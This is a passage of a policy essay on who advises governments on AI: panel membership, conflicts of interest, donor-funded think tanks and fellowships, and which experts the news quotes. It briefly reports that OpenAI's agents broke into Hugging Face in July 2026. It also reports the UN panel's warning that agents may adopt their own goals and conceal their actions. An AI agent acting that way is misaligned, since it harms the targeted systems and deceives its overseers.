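In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The advisers had asked for nearly the opposite. But the country had elected a new president in the meantime, and his administration would probably have refused to study discrimination no matter who asked. The episode is better evidence that advisers' influence depends on the party in power than that officials looked down on these researchers.

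### Where the members of the two international bodies work

The count below includes each person once per column, under the first current employer in the official list. The UN figures come from the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. The figures for the Safety Report's writers, including the chair, come from the contributor list in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The figures for its government nominees come from the UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, plus one Australian named in the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

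| Employer | UN panel | Safety Report writers | Safety Report nominees |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | 15 | 3 |
| Research institute or public research agency | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Think tank, nonprofit, small research group or news outlet | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Other company | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent or unclear | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 32 |

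A few members could be classified differently. Andrei Neznamov is classified under a research institute but is also a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank. Silvio Savarese is classified under Salesforce but is also a Stanford professor.

Academics are the largest group on the UN panel and among the Safety Report's writers. Most of the nominees who advise those writers are officials. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the Safety Report's writers work for a technology company, but 18 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed drafts.

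The AI safety community is much better represented in the Safety Report than on the UN panel. Twelve of the report's writers work at think tanks and small research groups, and most of these, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, specialise in advanced AI or extreme risks. The UN panel's clearest link to such a group is Bengio, who is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

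The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. Twelve are from Europe, 12 from Asia and the Middle East (counting Türkiye), eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from North America and one from Australia. Their employers are less varied than their nationalities. Six members work mainly at American universities, but only two of them are listed under the United States. The others are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Of the eight Africans, four are professors in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

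The selectors may have favoured candidates with prestigious employers, or successful researchers may simply have moved to rich universities before they applied. Telling these explanations apart would require the full list of more than 2,600 applicants. The panel is still much broader geographically than the Safety Report's writing team. Ten of its 26 university members work outside Europe and North America, compared with none of the writing team's 15.

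The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, the UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to it. The UN's nominee to the Safety Report, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, provided some of the Safety Report's secretariat, and it reports that several members of its community also worked on the UN report. Because of this overlap, an official should count the same warning from both bodies as somewhat less than two independent endorsements.

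### Scientific standing and political legitimacy

Governments tend to trust an institution that responds to their priorities and includes people from their part of the world, but its scientific credibility depends on the freedom to report what governments would prefer not to hear. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Without enough government involvement, the findings can become irrelevant to policy, but too much damages the science.

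The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) manages the tension with elaborate procedures. Governments help set its questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence. Each assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, and its briefs between reports go through less scientific scrutiny.

Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have a greater part in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the panel's members therefore have to write their own rules on evidence, disagreement and conflicts of interest, though few of them know how the UN works.

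The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is more specific about representation, requiring one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio and Ressa meet that requirement. They also bring different kinds of prestige, Bengio's among computer scientists and Ressa's among defenders of press freedom.

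Representation did not satisfy every government. In the debate on the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. An American official quoted by the Inquirer complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States is also missing from the 2026 Safety Report's list of nominating countries, although it had a nominee in July 2025. The scientists' eminence is unlikely to change the position of a government that rejects international oversight of AI.

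Choosing members for regional balance can add to an advisory body's scientific expertise. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and probably knows more than most Turing Award winners about how AI systems fail the people who speak them. Collins and Evans call this kind of knowledge contributory expertise. Regional balance is harder to combine with expertise on how a frontier model behaves inside the company that built it, because few people anywhere have seen that, and most of them work for the companies.

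### Whether membership tracks output

If members' backgrounds shape what an advisory body concludes, a report by machine learning researchers should devote more space to loss of control than one by lawyers and social scientists. Comparing the two international reports provides a rough test of this.

The Safety Report covers AI risks in about 51 pages. Loss of control has the longest section, at about eight pages. Cyberattacks get about seven, as do biological and chemical risks, and labour markets get about five. Discrimination has no section. This edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered.

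The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns in its executive summary that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, but none of its headings mention loss of control. Sections on human rights, information, culture and child safety take up about nine of the 31 pages of findings.

The UN panel gave loss of control less space than the Safety Report did. This looks like the predicted pattern, but the two groups of authors don't differ in the predicted way. Nearly all of the UN panel's members are computer scientists, engineers or other technical researchers. The few exceptions include Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. The Safety Report's writers include many policy researchers, so the UN panel may well be the more technical of the two.

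The two mandates explain the difference better. The General Assembly asked for an assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts, on behalf of countries that mostly don't build frontier models. The governments at Bletchley Park had stressed the dangers of frontier AI, and the Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. Bengio led both efforts, so his views can't explain why they differ.

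The UN Scientific Panel on AI may choose the subjects of its shorter briefs. The first was about loss of control and dealt with the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepted the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it called a different problem "more insidious and grave", namely that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

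In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that the panel should have focused on the company's legal liability. A panel of lawyers would probably have picked the same incident, since it was also alarming senators, so the choice of subject is weak evidence that the members' backgrounds mattered. The emphasis within the brief is better evidence, because lawyers might well have spent most of it on liability.

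In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had complained more broadly, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel emphasized catastrophic risk, treated the harms of existing systems thinly, and mirrored the research interests of its most prominent members. The contents list of the panel's report gives this only limited support. Of its eight headline findings, one is about AI agents and another is about capabilities advancing faster than attempts to measure and govern them. The rest deal with concentration, inequality between countries, the conditions that make AI useful, misinformation and human rights.

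Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the panel on different grounds, for defining AI in a way that avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. The definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". This wording could lead readers to blame the AI system when something goes wrong, and computer scientists may find it more natural than lawyers would. Salvaggio also found a sensible passage in the report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, so the panel was inconsistent.

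Two reports with the same chair, overlapping advisers and different mandates can't show whether membership drives content. Page counts are also a crude measure, since a writer can spend eight pages explaining why a danger is uncertain. A better test would compare several bodies with the same mandate but different members, or one body's drafts before and after its membership changed.

### The dispute over ties to AI companies' funders

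Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times, a British news outlet, exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The article appeared on 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief.

The UN says members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. When it announced the panel's July report, it described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". They serve in a personal capacity, but a member who is a research director at Meta is still paid by the company.

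The panel's July report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth. As Tucker and colleagues pointed out that month, the report gives no amounts or conditions for the donations, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The claim that any of these ties affected what the panel wrote is an inference. A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgment, but it can exist without affecting what they write. Tucker and colleagues said explicitly that the missing information wasn't evidence of capture. "Funders" of AI companies is also a broad category. An investor in Anthropic gains if the company grows, while a philanthropist who pays for AI safety research may want tighter rules for it. Someone with ties to both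 could face pressure in either direction, so such ties wouldn't obviously explain a brief about loss of control.

The critics disclosed more about themselves. The article mentions that Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors of Tech Policy Press, which published it, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account when judging the article, but it is harder to judge the panel's members in the same way.

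The UN has also lent its name to a body with much closer ties to industry. Common Dreams reported that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff would co-chair a new AI for Good Global Commission with the president of Rwanda, and that its members would include the head of Amazon. An official who hears that "a UN body on AI" has reached a conclusion would need to ask which body it was.

### Disclosure and appointment rules

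During negotiations, the UN tightened its disclosure rule from a draft that only "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts (UN, 2025) to one that "requires" it, both at nomination and for as long as they serve (UN, 2025). But the public gains little from these declarations if the UN doesn't publish them. Tucker and colleagues describe three existing models. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open model for the AI panel, along with a standing committee that could make members withdraw from particular topics.

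Disclosure of funding matters most for academics, because a professor's title doesn't reveal who pays for the research. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* gives the example of Andrea Renda, who held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at a European college throughout his time on an earlier EU expert group. When Representative Ro Khanna invited academics to a congressional roundtable to bring "some objectivity" to the AI debate, more than two-thirds of them had ties to large technology companies that Khanna didn't disclose, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Officials need to know the details of each tie, because it can be as slight as an old grant.

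The EU's AI Act goes further, admitting people to the scientific panel only if they can demonstrate independence from every provider of AI systems. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to apply this test to academics too, because AI companies had invested heavily in universities. Applied strictly, the test would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. The Safety Report retains some of this expertise by letting companies comment on drafts that other people write.

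The Safety Report's disclosure could still improve. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the original rules, calls for transparency about contributors' interests, but the 2026 contributor list gives only their employers. For the 12 writers from think tanks and small groups, knowing who funds the employer may matter more than knowing its name.

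None of these rules would correct a bias that a whole field shares. Forty computer scientists with no conflicts of interest to declare might still overrate the dangers their field studies. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the leading machine learning conference should establish what AI scientists agree on, partly because its reputation would make policymakers listen. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money but thinks it can manage the conflict. Even if it could, the result would mainly be one discipline's consensus, backed by that discipline's prestige. Appointing more economists, lawyers and people who run public services to advisory bodies would help more with questions about jobs or policing.

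Rules for recording dissent would also make endorsements more informative. The original Safety Report rules let government nominees who still disagreed with a near-final draft have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The UN panel's July report has only a general statement that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member necessarily endorses every point. If officials knew that nine of the 40 had rejected a particular finding, and why, they could give it less weight than one that all 40 accepted.

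## Studies of think tanks, fellowships and funders

A warning about AI may pass through a university centre, a fellowship programme and a government report before it reaches an official, and gain some standing from each. Typically, a donor pays a well-known university to open a research centre. The centre trains people, some of them take jobs in legislative offices and agencies, and those offices later cite the centre. An official who sees the citation will notice the university's name and probably won't think about the donor. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and the organisations' own records, which are much better at showing where money and people went than at showing influence.

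### From a donor to a White House report

The best-documented case is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies AI, computer chips and biotechnology. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start it. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents, and wanted them to have advisers who took accidents seriously.

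The foundation based much of its case for the grant on the centre's first director, Jason Matheny, who had led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. It asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him, and concluded that they considered him "well-informed and credible". It was therefore choosing partly by prestige, meaning his standing among the people it hoped to inform. Georgetown was also already well known in Washington. Doberstein's experiments suggest that the university's name would help, because the analysts in them trusted academics more than think tanks.

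By CSET's own count, the centre employed 95 staff and 78 students in its first three years, and 19 of them went on to public service. Tina Huang, a research analyst, used the centre's congressional fellowship to join the office of a member of Congress with a leading role on AI, and later said it was "amazing to see legislation emerge from my work!" Saif Khan, who studied chip supply chains, went to the National Security Council on loan from the university. According to CSET, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, took White House posts in 2021. Ben Buchanan, another early member, had become the White House's special adviser on AI by the time of *International AI Policy* (2024), a public interview at CSIS, another Washington think tank.

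Government reports cited the centre too. A White House review of supply chains in June 2021 drew extensively on its research about chip workers, and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, drew extensively on its research about chips. But Matheny had been a member of that commission, and by June 2021 he and Chhabra were working for the White House. The citations could reflect favouritism, or former colleagues may have known where the best research was, because very few people had studied chips as a security problem in 2019. Someone reading the White House review couldn't easily tell which. Citations by the Congressional Research Service, which has no such obvious connection, are better evidence that the work was good.

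Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. Six months after he did, it gave about $40 million more, which took the centre's total funding past $100 million. The new director, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the grant was "a huge tangible validation" of the centre's work, though it came from the donor that had launched the centre. CSET reported that it was giving more than 300 briefings a year by 2023.

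The Georgetown centre had its clearest successes on immigration, chips and China. Its founding donor may have wanted Georgetown's name on warnings about losing control of AI, but it mostly got work on other subjects. In 2025 the centre held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", although the donor had complained about that preoccupation. The researchers may have been following the evidence, or they may have learned what officials wanted to hear.

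The centre has recently focused more on frontier AI. CSET (2026) describes a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research, and outlines plans to expand the centre's work on the most advanced models. Helen Toner, the interim director who set out those plans, worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found the centre, and testified to the Senate in 2024 as a former OpenAI board member. An official could therefore encounter her opinion under three affiliations.

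### How the AI safety community trains and vouches for its members

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider community around such institutions, which they call an epistemic community, much as Haas used the term. Their qualitative study describes four ways the community keeps itself going. Online forums and career advisers draw in students and steer them towards jobs. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give members dates to plan around and cite. Research papers turn broad fears into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on them. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community continuing influence in public debate.

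The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a great deal of money into this community in 2022. His exchange went bankrupt that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving, so it didn't depend on any single funder.

*Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, draws on their study to argue that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. The study is weak support for that claim because it describes one community closely and deliberately leaves out others. The AI ethics community also has conferences and donors, and nobody has compared how well the two communities use them to gain influence.

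Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to the community. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* appeared in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It reports that a close-knit group of donors pays for many of the programmes that train safety researchers. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. METR, whose investigation supplied much of the detail senators heard in September 2026, has hired from frontier labs and from organisations in the same donor network. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences, one answered, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

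Members mostly defend their habits by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish without waiting for a journal, but a researcher in a hurry can still send a draft to someone likely to disagree with it.

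### Funded fellows in congressional offices

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. By its account, the first class of its technology policy fellowship had 15 fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It spent about $2.9 million on the 2022 cohort. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then look for a host, which may be a think tank in the first year and a congressional office in the second.

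*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised for Fortune an October 2023 Politico investigation of the programme. Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, and each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's AI hearings that year, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay these fellows' salaries. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

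Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first fellows on its website, but a constituent who spoke to one of these aides would have had no particular reason to look there.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He said that hosts and fellows decided what to work on, and that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

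These replies deal with instructions, but a programme can sway policy without giving any. If it mostly attracts people who already worry about advanced AI, the offices they join will hear about advanced AI. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, but neither fact shows what the typical fellow believes.

The Horizon Fellowship has since grown and shifted to the right, as Washington has. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Moskovitz and his wife gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023 through a second organisation. The fellowship was still recruiting in 2026, for jobs starting in 2027. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute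 for Public Service*, which recommends the charity to donors, says every fellow who finished has stayed in policy or public service.

The newer complaint is about export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority over foreign ones. His office didn't tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. National security hawks want similar controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator might well have written the bill without the fellow's help. A better test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but weren't matched. If the first group later sponsored more bills on the donors' concerns, the fellows would be a likely reason.

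### Companies' briefings

AI companies compete for the same staff's attention. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, says aides come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings fill this gap in aides' knowledge. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career staff in AI policy and helps sponsor a network for senior policymakers that offers dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say technology fellowships too often have links to industry.

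In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes the industry's $100 million political action committees that year. Compared with this spending, a philanthropist's fellows look less like a takeover of Congress, though Transformer's main funder has an interest in readers accepting that view.

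Companies are biased by revenue and donors by conviction, so their biases won't always match. Nvidia's experts know a great deal about chips, but they also have a reason to oppose limits on selling them. Still, the companies and the safety donors tend to agree that AI will soon be enormously powerful. An aide who hears this from both a lab's lobbyist and a donor-funded fellow may think that two opposed camps have confirmed it. People who deal with faulty welfare algorithms rarely have a donor to fund a fellow's year in a senator's office.

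### Why endorsements from one network count for less

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

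| Measure | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one community | 83% | about 50% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between communities that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58% | 53% |

The 50% is the figure expected if people in two groups of roughly these sizes chose co-authors at random. The other chance figures come from shuffling the labels on the real network. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few people hold the communities together, but the last row shows that almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same few people.

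The division may also be less sharp than 83% suggests. The researchers classified 51% of these authors as having work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Yet the percentages they report for each community and for the whole network fit together exactly if the calculation assigned every author to either safety or ethics.

Still, the result gives officials a reason to discount agreement within a community. Co-authors share data, methods and sometimes mistakes. Suppose one safety institute announces that a model deceives its users, and a second institute, full of the first one's co-authors, agrees. If both rely on the same test, the second endorsement adds little, as with Goldman's copying endorsers. An ethics researcher who did not help design the test, and who may want to find fault with it, would give a more useful second opinion. The same applies in reverse when ethics researchers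 endorse one another's findings on discrimination.

Many think tank analysts and campaigners never write conference papers, and co-authors can disagree about policy. A map of which institutes share donors and former staff would therefore be more useful to an official than a map of papers.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers share some concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms already happening, and safety papers more with anticipated risks from AI's capabilities, but both communities worried about opaque systems, research that others can't reproduce, and inadequate governance. An official could reasonably give these shared concerns extra weight.

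Officials who invite one expert from each side may still hear two lists of priorities that nobody has cross-checked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe panels at which each community states its own priorities and avoids the hard questions about the other's.

### What policymakers consult

Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in 2026, and 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% the year before. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that this puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to find it helpful in forming their views (30% against 23%).

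The survey covers policy in general, and people can easily misjudge what has influenced them. If the answers are roughly right, though, many policymakers now learn about AI from a product made by a company they may have to regulate. A chatbot could weaken the effect of prestige by summarising an argument without naming its author. It could also strengthen that effect by favouring the institutions that other documents cite most, so that a centre like Georgetown's would keep benefiting from years of citations. Researchers could test this by asking the main chatbots the same questions about AI risk and counting how often they name each institution.

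Party also affects whose research gets used. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (Science, 2025) linked policy documents to the scientific papers they cite. Democratic-controlled congressional committees and left-leaning think tanks cited research more than their Republican and right-leaning counterparts, and the two sides seldom cited the same papers. A university's name on an AI report may therefore carry less weight in a Republican office than in a Democratic one. A fellow working alongside Republican staff may have more influence than the university's name, especially since Hammond says technical talent is scarcest on the right.

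### Patronage and manufactured consensus

Critics say these networks manufacture consensus. When one donor pays for a think tank, a training programme, a fellowship and a news site, officials hear the same worry from four sources. If the donor supports only people who are already worried, the number of worried institutes depends on the donor's budget and is weak evidence of how serious the danger is.

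Defenders of this funding can answer that any new field needs patrons. Until recently, most academics regarded research on controlling advanced AI as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, and federal funders still have little interest in it. If its supporters had waited for ordinary grants, governments might have had hardly anyone to consult when language models suddenly improved. A donor's money also doesn't make a claim false. Critics of the companies have patrons too, and their arguments should likewise be judged on their merits.

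Both sides have a point, and whose point matters more depends on the kind of claim. Another investigator could examine the records behind METR's count of the OpenAI agents that joined the July attack, so METR's donors hardly matter there. Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction rest almost entirely on judgment, as do views about whether discrimination deserves more of a regulator's time. For claims like these, officials should care a great deal about how the experts got their jobs.

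The CSET case counts against the claim that donors dictate what think tanks say, because the centre's work didn't simply repeat the fears of its donor, Open Philanthropy. It supports the milder claim that donors influence which experts policymakers hear from. Open Philanthropy made it much more likely that people it trusted would take part in policy discussions, and a donor with different worries could have done the same for economists who study job loss.

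### Technical staff inside the legislature

Legislatures could depend less on all these patrons if they employed more experts of their own. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its studies. When it closed, it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, one of Hammond's colleagues, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which is about twice what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025.

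Congress has rebuilt part of what it lost when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing". Germany never closed its equivalent office, and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from civil service pay limits so it could compete for specialists, though the institute belongs to the government, not Parliament.

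Even people who run or defend fellowships want government to have its own expertise. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs the capacity "in-house, permanently". Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do good, but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself. He says Congress doesn't seem to want to hire them, because voters assume it already has too many staff.

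Permanent staff would bring some of the same problems. Many of the people qualified for such jobs have trained at frontier labs or in donors' programmes, and a former fellow on a public salary keeps the same friends and assumptions. A legislature would need to hire people from several communities, including some who have run benefit systems or investigated discrimination. In the meantime, offices could list who pays each fellow beside the fellow's name, at almost no cost.

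## Counts of which experts the news quotes on AI

Many officials first come across AI experts in newspapers. ControlAI's adviser takes press cuttings to parliamentarians, and an aide who needs a witness on AI at short notice will probably start with names from the news. The European Parliament's research service also follows AI coverage. With the European Commission's science service, it published *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the topics and tone of 293,729 mainstream articles, written for the Parliament's members and staff.

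Being quoted in the news can add to someone's prestige as well as reflect it, because readers see that a journalist thought the person worth asking. Several studies have counted whom the news quotes on AI, but mostly to find out whether companies dominate the coverage, not whether officials act on it.

### Academics in the news up to 2019

The usual starting point is *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The institute's researchers searched Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who listed AI or a closely related field as their specialty. They picked the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets, from September 1980 to September 2019, for each name alongside words related to AI.

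The ten most mentioned academics received 76.9% of the news mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of each group had none. Britain's ten most cited academics had 27.4% of their group's citations but only 7.5% of its mentions, and the American figures were 20.2% and 3.6%. A statistical model that accounted for field, career length, gender and industry ties showed no relation between citations and mentions.

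Everyone in the sample was already among the most cited AI researchers in the country, so the comparison was between eminent people and very eminent ones. Reporters may still consider scholarly standing when choosing whom to quote, because calling only top professors and quoting whoever answered would produce the same result.

Ties to industry made a much bigger difference. The 16% of academics who had them received 18.3% of the citations and 64.8% of the mentions. In the model, an industry tie went with 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, though the Reuters Institute researchers warned that these estimates were very uncertain. Simple averages from their figures give smaller ratios, about eight in Britain and eleven in the United States.

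The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had caused the coverage. Big technology companies have large press offices, and one British journalist reported getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire people who are already well known, so the experts' fame may have come before their jobs. Another journalist complained that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, had "bought up everybody". Comparing each person's mentions before and after they joined a company would help show whether joining increased their coverage.

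The sample also left out many people who now warn governments about AI. It didn't cover Canada, where Hinton and Bengio had university posts, or executives and campaigners without an academic affiliation. And a mention isn't always a quotation, since an article may name a scientist only because a company has hired them.

### Company voices since ChatGPT

The New Protagonist Network, a project on the technology industry's influence over the media, examined a sample of AI articles published in The New York Times from January to March 2024. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports that 67% of the people quoted in the sample worked in the commercial technology industry. The project's summary, *Selective Perspectives*, reports that 6% came from civil society organisations.

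Barakat also noticed that the paper called industry people "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The word "outside" could matter to a legislator's aide because it implies that the real experts are inside the companies.

In the 67% figure, however, a spokesman who denies an accusation counts as an industry voice, just as a company scientist who explains a discovery does. One of the articles was about a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company X had brought against a group that studies online hate. Readers of such a story learn the company's side but have no particular reason to treat its people as authorities on AI.

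Barakat suspects that other mainstream outlets follow the same pattern, but The New York Times may not represent them well. Nieman Lab (2023) explained that researchers use it so often partly because many universities can't afford any other digitised newspaper except The Times of London. The New York Times is a better choice for studying what officials read, since it is one of the most influential papers in the country.

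In German coverage of language models, scientists were quoted as often as businesspeople. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, examined ten newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Of the 1,247 appearances by people quoted on language models, 30% came from business and 30% from science. If scientists whose research was tied to companies or other interested organisations are counted with business, the split becomes 34% business and 26% science.

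Attention was also more widely spread than in the older British and American data. About 83% of the people appeared only once, and even Musk and Altman each made up less than 3% of appearances. But the 17% who appeared repeatedly accounted for 43% of appearances, so a regular reader would still have seen familiar names often. The Reuters Institute figures look more concentrated partly because they divide mentions among academics chosen in advance, rather than among everyone in the articles.

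Lüders and colleagues classified these people by type of expertise, adapting distinctions from Collins and Evans. Of the appearances they classified as expert, 41% were by people who can develop AI systems, 25% by people who assess the consequences of AI, and 20% by people who study how it works. An official choosing a witness would find this breakdown more useful than a list of employers.

However, the method still relied on people's employers as evidence of their expertise. In their worked example, the researchers classify Altman as an expert in developing language models because he is associated with OpenAI. Altman is an executive, and the example's quotation, about ChatGPT's limits, required no engineering knowledge. Many businesspeople had less claim to expertise than Altman. In an earlier version of the study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, about half of the businesspeople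 quoted in the summer of 2023 spoke only as people who used AI or were affected by it.

Counting by computer causes worse problems. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland over the two years before ChatGPT. Human readers recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles, and attributed 3% to politicians. An automated analysis gave politicians 33%, more than any other group, because the software counted people who were merely the subject of a sentence. The human readers attributed 63% of the interpretations to the journalists themselves, so experts contributed a smaller share than a list of quoted names would suggest.

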